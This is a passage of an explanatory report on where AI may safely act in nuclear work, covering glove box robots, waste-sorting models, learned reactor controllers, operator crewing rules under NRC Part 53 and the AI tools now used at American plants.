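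Hume (2024), in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, presented the glove box for UKAEA as a first-of-a-kind safety case, and warned against using advanced AI where much depends on it. The narrower projects follow that advice. For example, a sharp-object detector may miss a blade, but it only warns a remote operator and does not control any movement.

### A simple guard for a pond robot

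*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for an imaginary robot that surveys a storage pond, where spent fuel lies under more than 10 metres of water. A trained model helps the robot navigate, and the main hazard in the analysis is a collision with the pond or its contents. Anderson and Dennis judged that a collision would give someone a dose of less than 2 millisieverts, about as much as a person in Britain gets from natural sources in a year.

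One of Anderson and Dennis's two solutions is a ring of "cat's whiskers" around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts the power to the propellers. This works whatever the AI does, and engineers can calculate how reliable it is because it has so few parts. The whiskers have to be long enough for the robot to stop before it hits the object. If the robot moves at 0.2 metres per second and the water slows it at 0.1 metres per second squared, it drifts 20 centimetres after the power is cut. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a licensee could use this guard now.

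The navigation still has to be reasonably good. If the robot keeps bumping into things, the switches will wear out and the operators may be tempted to disable them. Cutting the power may also strand the robot in the middle of the pond, and being unable to retrieve it is another of the listed hazards.

Anderson and Dennis's other solution would let the robot steer away from obstacles. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, works alongside the image classifier, and either can trigger the avoidance manoeuvre. If the classifier misses an obstacle, the second sensor can still trigger the manoeuvre, though the classifier's false alarms can cause unnecessary manoeuvres. A rule-based program chooses the manoeuvre, and a model checker examines the program's rules. Anderson and Dennis make no claim about the classifier's reliability. They consider this solution feasible in the medium term, once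 suitable programming languages and verification tools exist, because the current tools are academic software.

The whisker guard is simple because the pond robot never needs to touch anything, so any contact is an error. But a glove box arm touches objects constantly. A contact switch trips whether the arm is gripping a can or crushing it, and a force limit low enough to protect a fragile can may stop the arm from lifting a heavy pipe.

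The pond case also assumes at the outset that an earlier study had found an autonomous robot necessary, and for many nuclear tasks that necessity is the hardest point to establish.

### Weighing the dose saved against a breach

The usual argument for a robot is that it spares workers a radiation dose. Take an invented robot that saves 50 person-millisieverts a year, for instance by sparing 25 workers 2 millisieverts each. If it breaks the containment, the people nearby and those who clean up receive 2,000 person-millisieverts between them. With f extra breaches a year, compared with doing the work by hand, the expected saving is:

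50 − 2,000f

The saving falls to zero when f is 0.025, or one extra breach in 40 years. On average, the robot saves 30 person-millisieverts a year with one extra breach in 100 years, but adds 50 a year with one in 20 years.

The licensee could not establish such a rate by running the robot and waiting, because showing at 95 per cent confidence that breaches occur less than 0.025 times a year would take about 120 years without one. It is more practical to assume, as in the sandbox, that the AI will hit the wall. If it does so 50 times a year, the wall must give way in no more than 1 in 2,000 impacts to meet that rate. Engineers can test a wall panel for this, and a panel that easily withstands the arm's full force could fail far less often.

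A net reduction in dose is not enough to satisfy ALARP. Suppose the robot causes 0.02 breaches a year and still reduces the total dose by 10 person-millisieverts a year. If a force limiter would cut the breach rate to 0.002, it would avoid another 36 person-millisieverts a year, and the licensee would have to fit it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to that gain.

The calculation also doesn't show how the dose is divided among people. A breach that results in 2,000 person-millisieverts might give 100 people 20 millisieverts each (the normal annual limit for a British radiation worker) or four people 500 each. No licensee could treat the two as equivalent, even though the total is the same.

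ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018) explains that licensees normally demonstrate ALARP by applying established good practice and standards. They seldom do it by adding up costs and benefits. The paper's example is a crane retrieving waste from an old silo, where digging too deep could release a pocket of hydrogen. Passive ventilation is the most important protection and is in Class 1, argon gas that prevents ignition is in Class 2, and a programmable limit on the grab's depth is only in Class 3. An AI that chose where to dig could be useful, but the protection against an explosion would not depend on its choices.

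### Why teleoperation is harder to beat

Remote control, or teleoperation, also takes the worker away from the radiation. If a remote-controlled arm saves 48 of the 50 person-millisieverts of dose, switching to AI saves only 2 more. That extra saving would disappear if the AI caused 0.001 more breaches a year than the remote operator, or one extra breach every 1,000 years. If both arms need the same maintenance, there may be no extra saving.

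Speed is a better argument for AI. Mulvana and colleagues note that skilled glove box operators are scarce and expensive to train, and that an AI could work continuously. Clearing 35 boxes a year instead of 20 would cut the time needed for Sellafield's 700 from 35 years to 20.

The benefit of faster clearance depends more on the condition of the waiting boxes than on the AI. If clearance proceeds steadily, each box waits an average of 17.5 years at the slower rate and 10 at the faster one, so the faster programme avoids 5,250 box-years of waiting. If inspecting each box exposes workers to 0.05 person-millisieverts a year, the faster programme avoids about 260 person-millisieverts, less than a seventh of the dose from a single breach. The argument for speed is much stronger if a waiting box also has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a leak as bad as a breach, because the faster programme then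 avoids about one such leak.

Safety cases can include this kind of benefit. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) encourages licensees to consider the risks over a system's whole lifetime and to include strategic benefits beyond the immediate task. The licensee would still have to compare the AI with other ways of working faster, such as training more remote operators or automating the routine movements between their decisions. A calculation of this kind cannot show that an AI would clear boxes faster than a good operator, so that has to be tested in trials.

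### What robots on nuclear sites decide

The Sellafield arm shows that licensees can already justify using a remotely operated robot inside a contaminated glove box. *RrOBO world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean up* calls it the first robot arm fitted and operated inside an active glove box. According to Construction Management, the team deployed the system in two glove boxes at the site's MOX Active Demonstration Facility after months of design work and tests elsewhere. Because operators control the arm, the safety case does not have to justify any decisions by a trained model.

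Other robots mainly collect information. PoliticsHome's *NDA group launches £9.5 million partnership to revolutionise nuclear waste management* mentions a snake robot at Dounreay in Scotland that inspected an area sealed for more than 40 years, and a four-legged robot at Trawsfynydd in Wales that gathers data for dismantling a reactor. It describes only the Welsh robot as autonomous.

The table compares these robots with two still in development. The division of decisions is partly inferred from the published descriptions, and the last column gives plausible consequences rather than recorded accidents.

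| Robot | Status | What it decides | What people decide | What a wrong decision could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glove box arm, Sellafield | Used in active glove boxes | Nothing about the task | Every movement | A dropped object or breached containment |
| Snake robot, Dounreay | Used for inspection | No autonomy reported | Probably the route and what to inspect | A lost robot or blocked access |
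| Four-legged robot, Trawsfynydd | Used to gather data | How to move and collect data | Where to send it and how to use the data | A lost robot, damaged equipment or misleading data |
| RoBox, Culham | In trials when last described | Some functions under trial | Remote movements and which sequences to run | A damaged sample or breached containment |
| Auto-SAS waste sorter, Oldbury | In development | The type of waste and its container | The rules for accepting waste | Misclassified waste or a dropped object |

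The robot already in use and described as autonomous navigates and collects data, while the arm that handles contaminated material relies on a person. This division fits the consequences of their errors. A survey robot that takes a wrong turn can often stop, and it leaves the radioactive material where it was. If it gets stuck, as some did at Fukushima, the licensee may lose only the robot. An arm that puts the wrong object in a container changes the physical state of the plant, and nobody may notice until the container is opened decades later.

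Navigation can be riskier than handling objects. A four-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power near a stairwell or a fragile pipe could make it fall. A faulty survey can also mislead the people who plan the dismantling. By contrast, an arm that moves clean, light objects inside a strong container may do no harm even if its control system makes poor decisions.

### Sorting waste with an imperfect model

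Auto-SAS is the most direct attempt to let a machine decide how to handle waste. AtkinsRéalis' *NDA group launches £9.5 million partnership to revolutionise nuclear waste management* (2025) announced up to £9.5 million over four years for a system at Oldbury, a former nuclear power station. Sensors will classify each item and robot arms will send it to the appropriate disposal route, according to National Technology News' *NDA group announces pioneering robotic waste sorting system for nuclear sites*. Find Tender's *Automated Sort and Segregate (Auto-SAS)* gives the goal as a large-scale demonstration with active waste, so even if the system succeeds, it would not yet be a routine plant. The contract ends on 31 March 2029 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

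Sites currently avoid the most dangerous sorting errors by treating mixed waste as if it were all in the higher category. The Engineer's *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to invest £9.5m in autonomous radioactive waste sorting project* reports that they classify it as intermediate-level waste or plutonium-contaminated material. This is cautious but expensive, because much of the waste could take a cheaper low-level route. The NDA estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million in storage and disposal.

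Licensees took a waste-sorting proposal to a second sandbox, which finished in March 2026. According to ONR, an AI model replaces a manual step by finding specific items visually, and a separate gamma detector without AI checks their radioactivity. The model detects about 80 per cent of the target items. The manual process misroutes no items, and the licensee wants to work faster without misrouting any.

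These two figures measure different things. Whether an 80 per cent detection rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the items the model misses. Suppose there are 900 low-level items and 100 intermediate-level items. If the model picks out low-level items and everything else stays in the higher category, it finds 720 and leaves 180 to take up expensive space. If it also wrongly picks out 5 intermediate-level items, a detector that misses 1 in 100 would let through an average of 0.05 of them.

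In the reverse design, the model picks out intermediate-level items and everything else goes to the low-level route. It misses 20 of the 100 intermediate-level items. If the detector checks only the items the model picks out, those 20 go to the low-level route unchecked. The model is equally good at finding its targets in both designs, but in the reverse design its errors are hazardous. To make that design safe, the detector would also have to check everything the model did not pick out.

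The gamma detector can miss plutonium, because plutonium's gamma rays are weak and a plastic bag can stop the alpha particles that make up most of its emissions. A heavy metal object can also shield a small source behind it. The record of the manual process also needs careful interpretation, because zero errors in 300 items would support a claim only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100.

The same sandbox covered a proposed model that would analyse video of falling drops of radioactive sludge, measure how they change shape and estimate how runny the sludge is, so that an operator can decide how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If the model is right about each drop 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will meet that target in about 90 per cent of sets. Errors on drops from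 one batch filmed by one camera are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be lower. Qualified staff make the final decision, which keeps this use at the advice level, but they would need another indication of the sludge's properties to catch an estimate that is wrong but plausible.

ONR found no fundamental reason these proposals would be incompatible with existing rules, but stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position. ONR (2026) expects specific applications to go through its standard process. Both sandboxes therefore made it clearer what evidence to bring, but neither authorised an AI to handle waste.

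### Which tasks could move to limited control

Survey work is the easiest place to start. A robot could choose its own path through a mapped room with a level floor, provided that a separate safeguard stops it near obstacles and people can retrieve it. The operator would still choose the room and the job. A licensee could justify this mainly by showing that the robot is too light and slow to damage anything important, which takes much less evidence than showing that it navigates well.

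Inside a glove box, an operator could bring the gripper to within a few centimetres of an object and let an AI complete the grip. The AI would adjust the gripper's angle and position, while a conventional limiter controlled its speed and force. The operator could stop it at any time. This is reasonable for robust objects in a container that can withstand the arm's full permitted force. For a 60-year-old glove box, someone first has to measure how much force the windows, seals and gloves can take.

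Waste sorting could also move to limited control if the model only selects candidates for the lower category. Every candidate would need a measurement suited to the radiation it might emit, and any doubtful item would stay in the higher category. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as evidence accumulates, which requires a facility flexible enough to change. A licensee might measure every item at first and later reduce the checks for one well-understood type of waste.

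For now, a remote operator should control cutting, untangling pipework and passing items out of the box. A bad cut cannot be reversed, and pulling one pipe may move others. A force limit does not prevent the main hazards of these tasks, and the published work does not show how often an AI would choose a dangerous action.

Licensees could collect some of that evidence during ordinary teleoperation. While a person drives the arm, the AI could propose each movement without carrying it out, and reviewers could count the dangerous proposals. If none of 2,995 independent proposals were dangerous, the licensee could claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. At 50 independent movements a day, this would take 60 working days. But the person's movements keep the scene orderly. An AI acting alone might nudge a can and then have to grip it from an angle that never appeared in the recordings, so licensees would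 then have to run physical trials with harmless objects.

The licensee should use the same recordings to count the operators' mistakes. People also drop objects and bump into walls, and a licensee that does not know how often this happens cannot show that the AI would do better.

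## Reactor control: what AI may run, and who must stay in charge

A licensee can put an AI-controlled arm in a container strong enough to withstand anything the arm does. A power reactor has a containment building too, but no regulator would accept it as the routine safeguard against an AI's mistakes, because the fuel may already have melted by the time the building is needed. Whether an AI could safely take over a reactor function therefore depends on the function and on what would still protect the core if the AI made a mistake.

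### Adjusting power, tripping the reactor and managing an accident

Most power reactors are pressurised water reactors. Operators change their power with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and with boron dissolved in the cooling water, which does the same more slowly. Conventional controllers already move the rods to keep the coolant near its target temperature. Following electricity demand through the day is harder because of xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons strongly. After power falls, xenon builds up for several hours before it decays. It may also build up unevenly, so one end of the core produces too much power even though the total is right. An AI could plan the rod and boron changes ahead of time, or use less computing to reach the same answers as a conventional planner.

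Tripping the reactor is a much simpler decision. The protection system typically has four separate channels that compare measurements with fixed limits, and any two can trip the reactor. The trip cuts the current that holds up the control rods, which fall into the core within a few seconds. AI has the least to add here. It might recognise a fault before any measurement reached its limit, and designers could let it request a trip but not prevent one. If it missed a fault, the conventional system would still act. However, an AI that decided once a second would make about 31.5 million decisions a year, so one false alarm per million would cause about 32 unnecessary trips a year, compared with an average of fewer than one unplanned trip a year at American reactors.

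In an accident, automatic systems start emergency pumps and diesel generators and close valves to seal the containment. Under ONR's safety principles, equipment should handle faults that need a response within about 30 minutes, without help from operators. Once these systems have acted, operators follow written procedures, many organised by symptoms such as falling pressure, so they can act before they know the cause. An AI could help them diagnose the fault, predict how it will develop and choose the next step.

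The crew would probably welcome help most during an accident, but data on accidents are scarce, and the accident might damage the sensors the AI relies on. A conventional protection system backs up an AI that adjusts power in normal operation, but by the time an AI is managing an accident, some of the plant's protection has already failed.

### Why a trip does not end the hazard

A trip stops the chain reaction but not the radioactive decay of the substances that fission has already produced. If a reactor has run at power P₀ for T seconds, a common approximation for its decay heat P, t seconds after the trip, is:

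P/P₀ = 0.066[t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

The table applies this to a reactor that has run for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat, the output of a large power station.

| Time after the trip | Share of full power | Heat produced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 MW |

At atmospheric pressure, 32 megawatts of heat boils away about 50 tonnes of water an hour. A day later, the core still boils away more than 20 tonnes an hour. If nothing replaces the water, the fuel eventually overheats and melts.

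Better judgement about when to trip the reactors would not have prevented the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. The three reactors that melted down had all tripped correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and knocked out most of the power supplies that the cooling systems needed.

For the program that adjusts reactor power, tripping the reactor is a reasonable response to almost any serious error, as long as the program cannot control or disable the cooling systems. An AI that manages cooling after an accident cannot use a trip as its safe state, because the reactor has already tripped. If the AI turns off the wrong pump, a person or another system has to detect the error and turn the pump back on.

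### Learned controllers in reactor simulators

Recent studies of learned controllers focus on normal operation. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained neural networks to copy a conventional planner for a pressurised water reactor. Two of the three work for Framatome, a French reactor builder. The planner uses equations for the core to predict the effect of possible boron changes, chooses the best sequence, and repeats the calculation as conditions change. It must always keep the imbalance between the top and bottom of the core within a strict limit.

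The networks learned from about 80,000 of the planner's decisions in 260 simulated periods of 48 hours, with another 100 periods added during training. The researchers tested four versions on 1,000 new periods. Working alone, each version computed a period in about 20 seconds, compared with nearly six minutes for the planner. But they broke the limit in 2.2 to 7.8 per cent of the periods. A year has about 180 such periods, so even the best version would break the limit in about four of them if real demand resembled the tests. A breach would not necessarily cause an accident, since the protection system would still be there, but no operator would want a controller that relied on it so often.

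The network that imitated the planner most closely broke the limit in 4.7 per cent of periods, while a slightly less accurate one broke it in 2.2 per cent. A licensee that chose between them on average accuracy would have picked the less safe one.

The researchers then used each network's output as the starting point from which the planner searched for a solution within the limit. Three of the four versions now had no breaches in 1,000 periods, and the calculation took 16 to 18 per cent less time than with the planner's usual starting point. The fourth, which used the largest network, still had breaches in 4 of the 1,000 periods. A bad starting point may therefore lead to breaches, perhaps because the planner stops at a poor solution close to it.

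A clean record over 1,000 periods also shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the breach rate is below 0.3 per cent, which allows for about one breach every two years. Beja-Battais and colleagues varied the demand and the xenon conditions but always simulated the same plant, so they did not test a structural change, such as equipment that no longer behaves as the equations assume. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026), on the same task, assumes that the controller knows the turbine's power schedule 30 minutes ahead. In both studies, the output represents boron changes that a human operator carries out, so a plant could introduce either system at the advice level.

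*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (2025) describes a learned model that supplements a simpler, conventional PID controller rather than replacing it. A PID controller corrects an error according to its present size, its accumulated past and how fast it is changing. The learned model adds a signal to help control steam temperature while the plant changes power by 9 to 15 per cent a minute. In simulated failures, the PID controller coped well when the learned signal disappeared. Control was worse when the signal stuck at one value, but the PID controller still brought the plant back to a steady state. A monitor for such a system should therefore check for a frozen signal as well as a missing one.

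Some researchers want to replace the conventional controller. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to write commands for two banks of control rods. Given the current power and a target power, the model produced six numbers that set how the rods would move, and a simulator calculated the final power. After training on 100,000 examples, the model came within 5 per cent of the target in 97.4 per cent of 2,000 tests. Two simple formulas scored 40.7 and 75.8 per cent.

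The comparison is less impressive than those figures suggest. A real controller continuously measures the power and corrects it, but the simulator accepts one command and reports only the final power, so neither the model nor the formulas could do this. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that better conventional controllers would beat their formulas. Every test also started with the rods in the same positions, and none included a sensor fault or abnormal operation.

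All 52 misses came from the 75 tests in which the model moved both banks at the same time. A fixed rule against doing so would have blocked every miss, but also 23 good commands, and the model would have needed another way to make the blocked power changes. The misses were all by more than 5 per cent but no more than 10, so the paper's claim elsewhere that the worst error was below 2 per cent cannot be right.

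*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned controller with a PID controller for microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory and deliver by lorry. The simulated reactor has eight rotating drums at the edge of the core, each with a neutron absorber on one side. The learned controller followed short changes in demand more closely than the PID controller. It also did better when the researchers added random noise to the power measurements, and it moved the drums less. Over 300 minutes, as xenon built up, the PID controller was more accurate, although the learned one stayed within 1 per cent of the target despite having trained only on short changes.

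The simulator treats all the neutrons in the core as one population, so it cannot show one side getting too hot. Such simplified simulators are common because reinforcement learning takes so many practice runs that a detailed one would be too slow. A licensee would have to repeat the tests in a detailed simulator, where the controller might behave differently.

### What an AI has moved on a real reactor

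In July 2026, researchers used a model trained by reinforcement learning to adjust the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a control system spread across computers in Idaho, the reactor and a cloud service in Virginia. The team first adjusted the power remotely with an automatic control loop, then added the model.

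The system could move one auxiliary control rod, which it used to smooth out small fluctuations in power. Nobody at Purdue moved a rod by hand during the demonstration. The reactor's own safety systems stayed in full control, and Idaho National Laboratory says they "always have the final say in this experiment". This is what Adelard calls limited control, backed by conventional protection.

Purdue had spent several years preparing the reactor. The university's *AI/ML for a Digital Twin of the Purdue Reactor PUR-1* (2023) shows an added actuator with its own support structure and guide tubes, which the team completed in May 2023. Slides by Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describe a related project to test "semi-autonomous control" experimentally. The project's Purdue team includes two licensed senior operators and one licensed operator, so the team developing the AI also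 knows how to run the reactor.

PUR-1 is an unusually low-risk place for such a test because it produces only about 10 kilowatts of heat, a 300,000th as much as a large power reactor. By the formula above, an hour after shutdown its decay heat would be only about 100 watts, even if it had run continuously for a year. The demonstration is good evidence that a learned model can send commands to a real rod over a long-distance link while separate safety systems remain in charge. It is very weak evidence about failure rates, since the laboratory's announcement omits the running time, number of adjustments and measured error. The announcement also does not compare the learned model with the conventional loop, which a British licensee would need to do to show that AI was the better choice.

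Idaho National Laboratory has a more ambitious plan called PROMETHEUS. According to POWER, a trade magazine, the laboratory's director told Congress in January 2026 that AI would design a reactor, help manufacture it, and operate it "with minimal human intervention". The next month, the laboratory announced that the chip maker NVIDIA would take part. PROMETHEUS will use data from two of the laboratory's reactors. NRAD is a 300-kilowatt research reactor, and MARVEL is a microreactor that should connect to a small local grid in late 2027 or early 2028.

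POWER reports plans for PROMETHEUS, not a reactor that AI already runs, and the plans leave the role of people unclear. The Department of Energy programme behind PROMETHEUS aims to cut operating costs by more than half with "human-in-the-loop" AI, which suggests that people would still approve decisions, but the director's promise of minimal intervention suggests otherwise.

### Who has to be in the control room

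American rules are written for power reactors controlled by licensed people. Under Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, each operator needs a personal licence for a particular facility. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, and then requalify regularly. Section 50.54 allows only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, to work the controls. Under paragraph (m) of that section, a single operating reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators on each shift, with a senior operator in the control room and another licensed person at the controls at all times.

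These rules do not prohibit an AI controller, since conventional controllers have moved control rods under the same rules for decades. But installing an AI controller would not reduce the required crew. A licensee that wants a smaller crew has to obtain an exemption or use a different set of rules.

NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, has already justified a smaller crew without relying on AI. In 2021, the NRC accepted its proposal for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. The reactors can shut down and cool themselves without operators or external power, so the crew has much less to do in an emergency.

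Part 53, a new, optional set of rules for licensing reactors, extends this reasoning. The NRC published it on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April (American Action Forum, 2026). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it creates a category of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which can meet the safety criteria in an accident without any human action. These plants may use "generally licensed" operators, who don't need individual licences from the NRC because the regulations grant a general licence to everyone who meets its conditions.

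A developer therefore qualifies for this category through the reactor's design. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) gives the example of a plant that does not rely on people for its core safety functions. A large reactor that needs operators in an accident would not qualify by replacing them with an AI. The safety case would then depend on the AI's decisions, and someone would have to justify a failure probability for those decisions.

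In a 2020 policy paper on microreactors, NRC staff listed remote and autonomous operation among the questions that existing rules did not fully settle. Part 53 allows for smaller crews and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. A developer can therefore propose them, but must still show that its own plant would be safe. The rules may change again soon, because the NRC is also working on a separate licensing framework for microreactors, its chairman, Ho Nieh, says in American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

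Britain has no equivalent table of crew sizes. Licence condition 12 requires licensees to use suitably qualified and experienced people for any work that could affect safety, and to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control operations where appropriate. The licensee assesses and appoints these people itself. Condition 36 requires it to have enough staff. A British licensee could therefore propose a smaller crew without needing an exemption, but it would have to show that the crew could do everything the safety case relies on, including taking over from the AI. A developer with a suitable design may find the American route more predictable, because Part 53 sets out the conditions for the concession in advance.

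### The case for fewer operators

The cost of a crew matters much more at a small reactor. Keeping four licensed people on shift all year takes 35,040 working hours, or 20 people working 1,750 hours each. If each person costs the licensee $200,000 a year, the crew costs $4 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the crew adds about 50 cents per megawatt-hour. At a 5-megawatt microreactor, the same crew would add about $100 per megawatt-hour, which could easily make the electricity too expensive to sell.

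Tunkle and colleagues make this argument for autonomous control, and add that it would allow microreactors to operate in remote places. A mine or an Arctic village may struggle to house 20 licensed operators as well as pay them. Purdue University expects one control centre to operate many advanced reactors remotely. If the crew in the example could supervise ten microreactors, the cost of employing it would fall to about $10 per megawatt-hour.

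Most of that saving comes from remote operation, not from AI. A conventional controller can adjust a reactor's output to match demand while people in the control centre watch several reactors and decide when to intervene. AI would save more only if it let the same people supervise more reactors, or handled situations that would otherwise need someone on site. The licensee would still have to pay for guards, maintenance and an emergency plan.

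Remote supervisors also have to divide their attention, as in the earlier example of the inspection robots. Suppose a storm cuts the grid connection to all ten reactors and they trip together. If the crew needs 20 minutes per reactor, it gets to the last one after three hours. The storm may also cut the data links, and a technician might need a day to reach a remote site. Each reactor therefore has to stay safe for at least a day without any human contact. If it can, running it without a local crew is much easier to justify, whichever kind of controller it uses.

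### Reactors that limit their own power

Designers can make a reactor less sensitive to bad control decisions. As uranium fuel heats up, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction. Power rises when reactivity, a measure of the chain reaction's balance, is above zero and falls when it is below. Suppose each extra degree removes 5 units of reactivity, and an AI wrongly turns the control drums enough to add 200. Power rises, but once the core is 40 degrees hotter, the heating has cancelled the 200 units and power levels off.

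A licensee could use this to limit the effect of any controller. If mechanical stops prevented the drums from ever adding more than 200 units, engineers could check that the reactor would withstand the extra 40 degrees, plus any brief overshoot. As with the stops on a cooling valve, this would hold for any decision the AI made about the drums. But the engineers would have to move the stops from time to time, because the drums need to turn further as the fuel runs down.

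Decay heat is also easier to remove from a small reactor. Doubling every dimension of a core gives it eight times the volume and roughly eight times the heat, but only four times the surface. An hour after a trip, a reactor that ran at 10 megawatts of heat for a year produces about 107 kilowatts. In a suitable design, that heat can escape through the vessel wall into the surrounding air without pumps, so the reactor stays in a safe state without power or further decisions.

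Large reactors can also cool themselves passively for a time. The AP1000, an American pressurised water reactor, can keep its core cool for 72 hours after an accident without operators or outside power. Water flows by gravity and natural circulation, although some valves have to open first. Passive systems can still fail, for example if a valve sticks or debris blocks an air duct. But engineers can test valves and inspect ducts, and neither becomes less reliable just because an accident is unlike anything in an AI's training data.

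A reactor with these features suits an AI controller much better, because mistakes do less harm. But the same features weaken the case for AI, since a simple controller may work well enough. University of Michigan's *Nuclear microreactor controller offers autonomous load following* (2025) describes a controller that uses the reactor's physics, without AI, to match output to demand. In detailed simulations, it controlled the reactor's heat output with an error of 0.234 per cent while staying within the safety limits. The university calls it autonomous, but it is probably closer to automation by the regulators' definition.

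That figure is not directly comparable with the results of Tunkle and colleagues, who used a simpler simulator and different tests, but it still gives developers a demanding baseline. An AI controller might justify the extra work on a safety case if it coped better with noisy sensors, needed less adjustment for each new reactor, or wore out the drums more slowly. Following demand slightly more closely would hardly be enough to justify that work.

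### What AI does at American plants now

Some American officials expect AI to take on a much larger role in nuclear power. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that at a symposium in Vienna in December 2025, a Department of Energy official and other speakers described AI that would design, build and even run nuclear power plants. American plants already use AI widely, but mostly for office work.

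IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, an October 2026 Chinese account of an IEEE Spectrum report, said nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received offers of AI tools that year and most had accepted. The tools mainly search records and help staff prepare documents. One supplier, Nuclearn, has more than 65 American partners. Trey Lauderdale, who runs another supplier, Atomic Canyon, does not expect AI to make decisions about plant operations even in the long term, because of regulations and risk.

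Atomic Canyon's assistant, NIVA, became available across the North American fleet in August 2026. Atomic Canyon (2026) says NIVA answers questions in plain language, cites its sources and searches for relevant experience from other plants. The company is developing a troubleshooting function. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists NRC guides, industry standards and technical reports among NIVA's sources. Users can check NIVA's answers against its citations, but the citations do not show them relevant records that NIVA missed. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Lauderdale said that the industry, which is short of engineers, cannot meet its goals without such tools.

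Other products are closer to operations. Nuclearn (2026) sells software that combines sensor data with maintenance records to help staff diagnose equipment problems and sort false alarms from real ones. The company says several plants already use it. In August 2026, Nuclearn announced that it would work with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators, on tools that include decision support for operators. These uses are limited to informing or advising staff, but a wrong suggestion during a fault could take up time the crew needs.

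AI also helps developers prepare applications for new reactors. NuScale Power (2026) is expanding its use of an AI platform in licensing, quality assurance and other work. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory says that AI can take an author 70 to 90 per cent of the way to a finished regulatory or safety document, but that an expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it.

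Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra objected to AI-written licensing documents in a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. They argue that licensing is how people work out whether a plant is safe, and that treating it as paperwork to speed up misunderstands its purpose. For example, an engineer who has to explain why a pump will start after a fire may discover that its cable runs through the burning room. If an AI writes a fluent explanation first, the engineer may check the wording without tracing the cable.

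Harter's condition meets this objection only if the expert repeats enough of the analysis to find such mistakes, which would use up some of the time saved. The objection is much weaker for AI that formats references or finds inconsistent figures. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor developer TerraPower, told reporters in October 2026 that the company uses AI both to check its plans and designs and to help with NRC permits. Checking is the safer of the two uses, as long as the engineers do their own analysis first and do not assume a design is sound because the AI found no errors.
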